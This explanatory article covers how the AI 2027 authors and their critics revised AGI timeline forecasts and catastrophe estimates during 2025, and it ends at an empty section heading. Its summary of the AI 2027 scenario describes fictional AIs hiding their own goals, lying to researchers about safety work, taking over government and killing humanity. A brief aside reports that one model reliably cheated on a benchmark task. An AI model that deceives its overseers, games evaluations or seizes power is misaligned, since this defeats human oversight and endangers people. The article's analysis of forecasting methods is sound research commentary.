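# How short-timeline AI forecasters revised their dates and risk estimates in 2025

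## What a timeline forecast and a risk estimate each say

An AI timeline forecast gives a date, or a range of dates, for AI reaching a stated level of ability. A risk estimate gives a probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The same person often gives both and can revise one without changing the other. During 2025, several forecasters who had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything) around 2027 moved their dates later, and in November 2026 some of them moved their dates earlier again. Whether they should have changed their risk estimates too depends on what each number meant.

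### The forecasters and AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked at OpenAI until 2024. He was known for a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that anticipated much of the next few years, including American export controls on AI chips. Eli Lifland, who ranks near the top of a long-running forecasting competition at RAND, specialised in the numerical forecasts behind the story. Thomas Larsen, founder of an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, drafted much of the scenario, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the blogger Scott Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but probably contributed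 a lot to its success by rewriting the drafts to make them engaging.

Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, where Lifland, Larsen and Dean also work. The nonprofit gets its money mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a separate nonprofit that does AI safety research. He publishes his own timelines, which Kokotajlo has publicly recommended.

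In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027. China steals the company's best model and is then only a few months behind. OpenBrain's AIs now do most of the research, and they develop and hide their own goals. Researchers catch the AI lying about safety research, the news leaks, and a small committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee decides against slowing down. The AIs reach superintelligence by the end of 2027, spread through government and the military, build a robot economy, and in 2030 release a bioweapon that wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a design whose reasoning people can monitor, and builds a superintelligence that answers to the committee. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, the committee uses its power in a way that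 is "largely good for the world". Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on a pause of two or three months being enough, but could not make one seem realistic.

### Milestones

A timeline forecast predicts when an event will happen, but "AGI" is a loosely defined event. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's write-up of the forecasting model it released that December, mostly replaces the term with a sequence of narrower milestones.

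The forecasts published with *AI 2027* were for the arrival of the superhuman coder (SC). In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) say a company has an SC when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. In December 2025 the team switched to an easier milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). An AC, also using 5% of the computing power, only has to get as much coding done as the project's human coders would without any AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this more plainly as the point where the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Since an AC can arrive before an SC, the change of milestone would by itself make a forecaster's headline date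 earlier.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) comes next. It can do all the coding and also matches the best human researchers at what the team calls research taste, which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company with a SAR would rather keep the AIs and fire every human researcher than have a team of the world's best researchers and no AI.

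Both coding milestones and the SAR concern work inside an AI company, but top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) must match or beat the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The team's test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of US remote-work jobs, though not all at once, if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

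Two people who name different years may agree completely if they are dating different milestones. In April 2025 Lifland got his TED-AI date by adding a year to his SC date, so comparing his SC date with another forecaster's AGI date would have suggested a year of disagreement that did not exist. Readers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of years, because the gap between milestones is not constant. In December 2025 Lifland gave the step from AC to ASI a 30% chance of taking under a year and a 60% chance of taking under three. The passage from full automation of coding or research to superintelligence is called takeoff, and its speed is a separate forecast.

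When the team writes "AGI" in the historical record of its own medians, it means TED-AI.

### Which year of the distribution

Even once the milestone is defined, a forecaster spreads probability over many years. The distribution usually has a long tail toward later years, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take decades. Here is an invented example of a forecast made at the start of 2026.

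| Arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 11% | 53% |
| 2030 | 9% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 21% | 83% |
| After 2035, or never | 17% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, is in 2029. The forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 72% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of it.

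The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario in November 2025 saying this and that their medians at publication had been somewhat later. Alexander had explained at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because it would be annoying to change. He suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Many people missed this, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspaper articles that compared the old mode with a date from the team's new model and reported the difference as a delay. The same comparison in the table above would show a two-year delay for a forecaster who had changed no numbers.

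A forecaster's median also moves later as time passes without AGI. Suppose 2026 ends without AGI and our forecaster learns nothing else. The 8% chance for that year drops out, the remaining chances scale up in proportion, and the median moves from 2029 to the start of 2030. Part of any shift to a later date comes from this effect.

There are two ways to get a single date from a model. One is to run it thousands of times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range, and take the median of the resulting dates. The other is to set every input to its own median and run the model once. The two dates can differ a lot. Suppose AGI needs two consecutive steps, and each takes one year with probability 60% and five years with probability 40%. The median for each step is one year, so the single run gives two years. But both steps take one year in only 36% of cases, and the median of the many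 runs is six years. A website that displays the result of the single run is therefore not showing a forecaster's median date for AGI.

Either figure can also differ from what the forecaster believes. The team keeps a separate all-things-considered forecast, which starts from the model's output and adjusts for whatever the model leaves out. In April 2025, Lifland's two models gave SC medians of 2027 and 2028, but his own was 2030 because he put some weight on the models being flawed or incomplete. The adjustments can go in either direction. In January 2026, he placed AC about a year and a half later than his model did, but TED-AI about a year and a half earlier because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

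### Time horizons

Much of the evidence behind these dates comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the AI's predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone.

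The attraction for forecasters is that one scale covers models from many years, and that growth along it has been regular. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. With a steady doubling time, a date follows from one line of arithmetic:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

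Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours requires about 7.4 doublings. That is 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 30 months if each takes four.

Nobody knows what time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) needs or what shape the curve will take. Lifland's central guess for the required horizon was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half. At the 4.5-month doubling time they both used, the difference between their central guesses alone shifts the forecast date by more than two years.

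The team expects horizon growth to become faster than exponential at some point, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In one version of the April 2025 model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a geometric series that sums to ten times the first, so starting from a seven-month doubling, the horizon would reach infinity in under six years. METR (2026) pointed out that there is little data on how sharply the curve will bend, and that changing this one parameter of the AI Futures Model can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

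It is also uncertain how well the measure reflects real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly graded by machine, whereas most jobs are messier, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the charts greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can finish. The forecasters partly agree. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and they preferred coding uplift, which is how much faster engineers work with AI help.

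### Probabilities of catastrophe

The usual shorthand for a risk estimate is p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. People define the catastrophe differently. Some count only human extinction, while others count any AI takeover, even if people survive it. The broadest definition is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could include a lasting dictatorship run by humans with obedient AI. The endings of *AI 2027* show why the definition matters. In the race ending, the AIs have effective control before they kill anyone, so takeover comes before extinction. The slowdown ending counts as a success under the two narrower definitions, but someone using the broadest might hesitate to call it one because a small committee permanently controls the world.

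A p(doom) may also have a deadline. Without one, it covers everything that AI might ever do. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) sets a deadline when he calls it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control of the future during 2027.

A risk estimate may also be conditional. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe given Plan A, the internationally coordinated slowdown that his organisation recommends. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, he puts the risk at about 70% on the present course and the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%. Neither risk estimate can be worked out from the superintelligence forecast.

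What connects dates to danger is the law of total probability. Divide the future into periods in which AGI might arrive, and for each period ask how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives then:

total risk = Σ P(AGI arrives in period i) × P(catastrophe | AGI arrives in period i)

This example uses the invented distribution again, with invented conditional risks of 40% for arrival by the end of 2028, 30% for arrival from 2029 to 2035, and 15% for the last row, which is lower partly because it includes the possibility that AGI never comes. The total risk is 0.42 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.30 + 0.17 × 0.15, or about 32%. A timeline forecast supplies only the first number in each product. The second depends on things like how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intended and how governments behave, which benchmark trends don't measure.

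If a risk estimate has a deadline, the second number becomes the chance of catastrophe by that date, so it also depends on the delay between arrival and catastrophe. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in 2027 and the killing happens in 2030, so an estimate of the risk of extinction by the end of 2029 would exclude that scenario.

Published timelines also tend to be conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic's headline chart assumed no large-scale catastrophe, no serious supply disruption and no slowdown, whether imposed by governments or chosen by the companies. The November 2026 forecast likewise assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. A p(doom) normally allows for the chance of a slowdown, so the arrival probabilities in the formula must allow for it too, which makes the implied arrival dates somewhat later than the headline ones.

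## Dates at the start of 2025 and at the publication of AI 2027

### The record before 2025

By the start of 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both been moving their AGI dates earlier for years. The table gives the medians that the AI Futures Project later collected from their posts, comments and survey answers. A dash means the project lists no AGI forecast for that time.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
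|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

The oldest entries are reconstructions. In 2018, on the forecasting site Metaculus, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised that to 40%. Years later, the project guessed from those percentages that his medians had been 2070 and 2050. His 2030 entry was for a "point of no return", which need not be when AGI arrives. Lifland's 2060 comes from a later remark that he had once roughly shared the timelines of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity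 evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky was dating "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the early entries mix several milestones, differences of a few years between them mean little. But the mix can't explain why Kokotajlo's median moved about four decades earlier and Lifland's nearly three.

Lifland had better reasons for some of his revisions than for others. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought AI safety attracted people who already expected AI soon. By July 2022 AI systems had done much better than he and other forecasters predicted on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge, and he moved his date to 2050. He no longer remembers exactly why he then moved it to 2038, though he suspects GPT-4 was part of the reason. He attributes the next move, to 2035, partly to spending a lot of time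 around people with shorter timelines. That isn't a strong reason by itself, although his colleagues may have known things that he didn't.

Kokotajlo settled on 2027 much sooner and kept that date. Lifland described Kokotajlo's reasoning to AXRP. In early 2024, Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, which means working through many-step tasks, noticing mistakes and changing approach when something fails. Companies had done little training aimed at that skill, so he thought a few more factors of ten might be enough. He also extrapolated benchmark scores and couldn't find a benchmark that would still be unsaturated after 2027.

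His median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, which shortened his expected wait from about four and a half years to two and a half. Two more years without AGI would by themselves have pushed the median later, so he must have thought progress in those years was at least mildly faster than he had expected.

### February to April 2025

In February 2025, about two months before AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo moved his median later, to 2028. Every previous change to either man's recorded median had moved it earlier.

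He said the main reason, among many, was "benchmarks and gaps", an argument Lifland and Jurkovic had been developing. It starts from the date when AIs will max out a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds the time needed to go from there to an AI that can do the real job. This bears on his point about benchmarks in 2024, since all of them might saturate by 2027 and there could still be years of work left.

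Kokotajlo added that he probably found the argument convincing because events such as the "pretraining slowdown" had already shaped his intuitions. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. By late 2024, many people in the field thought that expanding this stage was bringing smaller gains than before. Kokotajlo did not say how much of the extra year came from the slowdown rather than the argument.

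Lifland, by contrast, moved his date earlier, from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, because early versions of the same modelling gave shorter timelines than he expected and AIs scored higher than he would have guessed on the benchmark it used. The finished model led him to move it again, to 2031, by April. Between January and April, the same work had therefore made Kokotajlo's date a year later and Lifland's a year earlier, shrinking the gap between them from five years to three. This is roughly what should happen when two people with different starting points take the same evidence seriously. The team's forecasts at publication therefore showed no common trend toward later dates.

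### Extending the time horizon

The April 2025 model had two variants, both forecasting when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, extrapolated METR's trend to when AIs could handle tasks as long as an SC would need to. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then one of the best public models.

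Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real work timed against the best people with strong incentives. He converted this to a required horizon of ten years on METR's scale, which uses different tasks and a different way of timing people.

The 4.5-month doubling time was a compromise between the longer trend, which was more reliable, and recent trends, which were faster. METR's data showed a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and results on SWE-bench Verified, a separate coding benchmark, showed 2.5 months.

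The forecasters then had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. Lifland told AXRP that he had thought the accelerating curve was probably right, but gave the two main options similar weight because he wasn't sure there was much empirical support for acceleration and knew that others disagreed.

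The effect of this choice shows up in a calculation by hand with Lifland's central values. Ten working years are 20,000 hours, and getting there from a quarter of an hour takes about 16.3 doublings:

steady growth: 16.3 × 4.5 ≈ 73 months

accelerating growth: 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 37 months

The model adds about four months because a superhuman coder (SC) also has to be far faster and cheaper than a human engineer. It then subtracts a little over one month because companies' internal AI models are better than the ones they release. Counting from March 2025, an SC arrives in mid-2031 if growth is steady and in mid-2028 if it accelerates. Lifland gave the two possibilities almost equal weight.

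The full simulation draws each input from a range and also models AI speeding up AI research, which brings the dates forward. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. The most likely year was 2026.

### Benchmarks and gaps

The second variant starts from RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks that resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as making training code run faster. METR scores people and AIs on the same tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of them, dropping one because a model could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

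The median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result was about 0.6. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, a score that beats around 95% of the human attempts and that they took to be about what the best human could average. They fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of about 2.0 to the record scores over time, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland and the outside forecasters, from the company FutureSearch, used a range of September 2025 to January 2031 for the saturation date. Jurkovic's range ended in November 2026.

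An AI that saturates RE-Bench can do well-defined eight-hour tasks with a scoring program to check its work against. The model includes a list of what such an AI would still lack and estimates of how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each gap. These are the median estimates.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
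| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
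| Cost and speed | All of this at the SC's speed and price | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Whatever the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon gap is the largest for both Lifland and Jurkovic, and both calculated it from METR's trend. Because the two variants share this source, their rough agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data.

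Most of the other gaps had little data behind them, but Jurkovic's estimate for feedback loops was among the better supported. METR had sorted its tasks by how messy they were, and he checked how many months AIs lagged on the messier ones. On tasks of under an hour, the lag was 15 months, meaning that an AI had passed February 2025's best success rate on messy tasks that much earlier on cleaner ones. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. His final figure of three months was still mostly judgement, because he expected an AI that could already handle very large projects to have closed much of the gap. Lifland made several rough guesses for the same gap, had the chatbot o3-mini combine them into a range, and kept the result because it seemed about right.

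The last step converts months of 2024 progress into calendar time. If RE-Bench saturated at the end of 2026 and progress stayed at its 2024 pace, Lifland's 42.5 months would put the SC in mid-2030. His simulation gave December 2028, mainly because it assumes that AIs speed up research more and more as they close the gaps. He expected AI to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5 by the time the SC arrives, and Jurkovic expected 5.5. The model also halves the growth of computing power from 2029 and slows the growth of the research workforce from about 2028, which both delay the SC. One of the faults the team later found in the model was in the size of the speedup before the SC arrives.

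### From the models to the forecasters' own dates

Here are the SC medians from April 2025, with 80% intervals.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

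Each forecaster's own date was later than their model's, and Lifland's adjustment was the largest. He doubted the models themselves, and he also gave some weight to other models and rules of thumb, which on the whole pointed to later dates. It was sensible to discount a model with so many guessed inputs, but the size of the discount was also a guess, since the modelling gave no basis for choosing two years over one or five.

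He added only one year to get from there to AGI because he expected a feedback loop in which AIs that automate coding help build better AIs, which do more of the research. The strength of this loop was very uncertain, since each further improvement in software may be harder to find.

Lifland told AXRP that the length of this step depends on when it begins. If full coding automation arrives within a year, it will have taken little extra computing power and few new ideas, so getting from there to superintelligence will probably take less of both too. If automation arrives late, the rest is likely to be slow as well. A one-year gap is therefore a fair summary only for the middle of his distribution, and in the late scenarios AGI would arrive more than a year after the SC.

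Jurkovic had the earliest superhuman coder (SC) date, but even he did not expect progress as fast as the scenario's. In a reply that is evidently his, under the LessWrong post *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he put his AGI median in the second half of 2028 and called the scenario's progression close to his modal timeline.

### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

FutureSearch took part in the same exercise and accepted the same method, but its forecast was several years later. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gives the group's medians as January 2032 within the model and November 2033 overall. He says the forecasts roughly agree on when RE-Bench will be saturated. FutureSearch was more optimistic about the time-horizon gap. The forecasts differ on what comes after AIs can do long, well-specified coding tasks.

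The forecasters disagreed most about feedback. AIs learn to code partly from signals such as whether a program passes its tests, which real projects often lack. Lifland expected the skills that an AI learns on long projects to carry over to vaguer ones. Schwarz doubted this. He argued that if a software task takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long just to produce training examples or check the AI's answers, so it is hard to see how they could build an AI that does the task in much less time. The FutureSearch forecasters also noted that AI agents working on RE-Bench used the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts used it about three times. An agent that relies on a scorer this much may do much worse without one, though the group thought AIs could have overcome this by the time they passed the earlier milestones.

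Lifland and Jurkovic treated the number of lines of code an AI can handle as another quantity that doubles at a steady rate. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of half a million was a different kind of task, for which companies might need new training methods and artificial training data. Lifland and Jurkovic also relied on an estimate that the price of a given amount of AI output was falling about fiftyfold a year, while FutureSearch expected the decline to slow to about tenfold a year. For the catch-all category, FutureSearch worried most about coordination, since a large team of agents has to divide the work and combine the results.

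FutureSearch's objections and the replies to them are both plausible. In April 2025 there was hardly any evidence to settle the dispute, because no AI was close to the milestones in question. Whether a forecaster expected an SC in 2028 or in 2032 depended mostly on how much delay they expected from problems that nobody had yet encountered.

Factors outside the model added more than a year. Schwarz lists more government intervention or a geopolitical crisis, a setback at one of the leading companies, and companies not making superhuman coders their top priority. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) develop the last of these in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*. They point out that OpenAI had been talking more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI, whereas the scenario needs a company to spend most of its resources on AI for its own use. They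 also argue that delays compound, because slower progress than in the scenario would give governments more time to intervene, which could slow progress again.

FutureSearch's forecast of 2033 differs from the one in the published chart partly because the chart assumed no government slowdown.

### Why the story stayed in 2027

By the time AI 2027 was published, 2027 was no longer the median year for AGI for Kokotajlo, Lifland or Jurkovic. Alexander said at the launch that it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and would be annoying to change, but he did not explain how the scenario came to have that date. Lifland told AXRP that the first version dates from early 2024, when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. Kokotajlo's view changed about a year later, when the scenario was nearly finished.

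Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the AI 2027 story one period at a time, each building on the last, then discarded the whole draft and started over. Some inputs, such as the figures for computing power, were easy to replace, but moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would have meant reworking most of the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the project. According to Lifland, the takeoff forecast helped to space out the milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts mostly explained the team's reasoning and did not set the story's dates.

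There is also a better argument for using the mode. A detailed story has to pick particular events, and if it picks the most likely event at every step, it will contain too few surprises. Lifland made this point to AXRP about dramatic events in general. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story that always takes the most likely outcome never includes it, yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. Likewise, a war over Taiwan, a failed training run and a funding crisis might each be too unlikely to write in, but together these possible delays push the median later than the story's date. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, though he knew critics could have called each one improbable.

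This justifies setting a story earlier than the authors' medians if readers know about the difference. The numbers published with the story made the difference harder to see. Schwarz notes that the headline result came from the model alone, which assumes that some causes of delay won't occur and gives 2027 much more probability than the forecasters' overall views did. Lifland's date of 2030 and FutureSearch's date of 2033 were in a supplement's summary table.

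## June and July 2025: faults in the model and a trial of AI coding help

In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. In AI Futures Project's list of past medians, he attributed the change to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". The corrections came after outsiders had examined the April model's code and equations. "Downlift" almost certainly refers to a trial that METR published that month, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI. Lifland did not say how much of the two-year change came from each cause. Kokotajlo's listed median stayed at 2028 until August.

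### A curve that reaches infinity

In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the April model. Its main target was the accelerating curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

Lifland and Jurkovic had described the curve in words, so titotal worked out the equation. If the first doubling takes T months, the first n doublings take

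T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total time approaches 10T. With the forecasters' central value of 4.5 months for T, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The formula has no sensible value after that, and when titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the answer was a complex number.

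The 45-month limit depends only on T and the 10%, so the starting horizon hardly matters. Here is how long it takes to reach Lifland's required horizon of ten working years from two starting points, not counting any speedup of research by AI.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

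Starting from an AI that can do almost nothing adds more than 13 years to the forecast under steady growth, but only eight months under accelerating growth. When a Reddit user ran the published code with the 15-nanosecond start, the most likely date for a superhuman coder (SC) was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because many simulated runs used steady growth.

The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AIs already are. They argued that an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer, so the whole curve should shift later. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, since the 4.5-month estimate was for AIs with a horizon of about 15 minutes. But the accelerating forecast still depends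 on two uncertain numbers, the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. With a first doubling of seven months, METR's long-run figure, and a 10% reduction per doubling, the endpoint is 70 months away. With 4.5 months and a 5% reduction, it is 90 months away. The April model gave the doubling time a range but fixed the reduction at 10%.

METR's data aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. The team agreed that many curves fit the data and said they relied more on conceptual arguments.

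AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a fuller reply, came out late in 2025. It repeats the argument that AIs must eventually reach an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never could. It also argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction. Lifland expects the later doublings to be easier because planning and error correction help with every long task.

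Titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and the internet has far more tutorials and worked solutions for short tasks than for year-long projects. Titotal also rejected the idea of an infinite horizon, which literally means tasks that a person could finish only with unlimited time. Titotal thought a person could do almost anything in a long enough finite time. Lifland and Jurkovic had written in April that the horizon might stay finite if AIs keep failing more often as tasks get longer.

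If the team's arguments are right, they show that growth must accelerate eventually, but not that it was already accelerating at 15-minute horizons. Lifland's intuition, from coding projects he had worked on, was that substantial acceleration would begin at horizons of weeks to months. When he wrote down how hard he thought various doublings would be, he found that the model's formula was too aggressive at short horizons. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he said the method's two biggest limitations were that the curve's shape is hard to set and that people disagree wildly about how capable an AI must be to automate coding.

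The team withdrew one argument for acceleration. They had cited the shrinking delay between training and release, from a rumoured seven months or so for GPT-4 to one month for Grok 3, as a reason to expect faster growth. Titotal showed that it is a reason to expect slower growth, because if the older models existed long before their release dates, the same progress took more time than those dates suggest.

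The critique did not change the team's minds on the central point, however. They concluded that they should have given acceleration a higher probability than the 45% in Lifland's April forecast, and Lifland told AXRP that he gives it about 90% in the replacement model. By itself, that change would make the dates earlier, so other corrections must have made them later.

### AI speeding up research before full automation

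One of them concerned the part of the model in which AIs help with AI research before they can automate it. The model multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor that rises as AIs improve, with 1 being the pace without AI help. For Lifland, the factor started at about 1.1 and reached 8.5 when the SC arrived.

Titotal ran this part of the model backward. With Jurkovic's inputs, the factor for 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. Jurkovic had estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

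The cause was a coding error. Lifland intended the part of the factor above 1 to grow by a constant percentage with each step of progress, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code made the whole factor grow this way, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the SC, the factor should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9, but the published code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1.

| Progress toward the SC | Factor in the published code | Factor Lifland intended |
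|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One quarter | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| One half | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Three quarters | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| SC arrives | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The start and end values were right, which made the mistake easy to miss. The model then averages this factor with 1, because AI help doesn't speed up the growth of computing power. Halfway to the SC, the model therefore had overall progress running at about twice the normal pace instead of about 1.4 times. According to AI Futures Project, fixing this error alone moved the median SC date nine months later.

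After the fix, the accelerating curve, when run backward, fitted METR's measurements much better than before, while the steady curve fitted them worse. The team said they had been lucky, since they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it. The better fit is weak support for the accelerating curve, because it was accidental and the team had chosen the curve's shape largely by intuition.

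### Where the text, code and graph disagreed

Titotal found that the simulation code did not use the S-shaped curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. The curve put saturation between early 2026 and early 2027, but the forecasters had entered their own date ranges, and Lifland's spanned more than five years.

The team replied that they had published these ranges and their reasons for departing from the curve, and that judgement was appropriate here. Titotal had accused them of leaving the ranges out, but withdrew the accusation. The write-up had still made the forecast look more dependent on data than it was, so the team added a clarifying sentence. They also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose now that METR's time horizons were available, and said they had kept it partly because they were short of time.

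Titotal's other objection to the fitted curve was weaker. The team had set the ceiling of the S-curve at about 2.0 by judgement. If the ceiling is fitted to the data instead, it comes out at around 0.5, which implies that AI scores have almost stopped rising and an SC never arrives. The team answered that a ceiling that low makes no sense when the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0. That is a good reason to reject the fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that 2.0 is right.

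The team had also published a graph of past time horizons with a curve that reached an SC in March 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of it with new data points and said that the new results seemed to support the prediction. But the curve did not come from the model. The team wrote in the caption that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The original graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15. The team later found that the curve didn't match the caption either, because a bug had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm.

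They apologised and replaced the graph with one that includes real runs of the model. They added that the faulty curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical run to the same date, so the new data would have looked more impressive next to the correct curve. No calculation used the graph, so correcting it did not change anyone's forecast date, but readers who had compared new results with the faulty curve were not testing the model.

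### How far the corrections moved the dates

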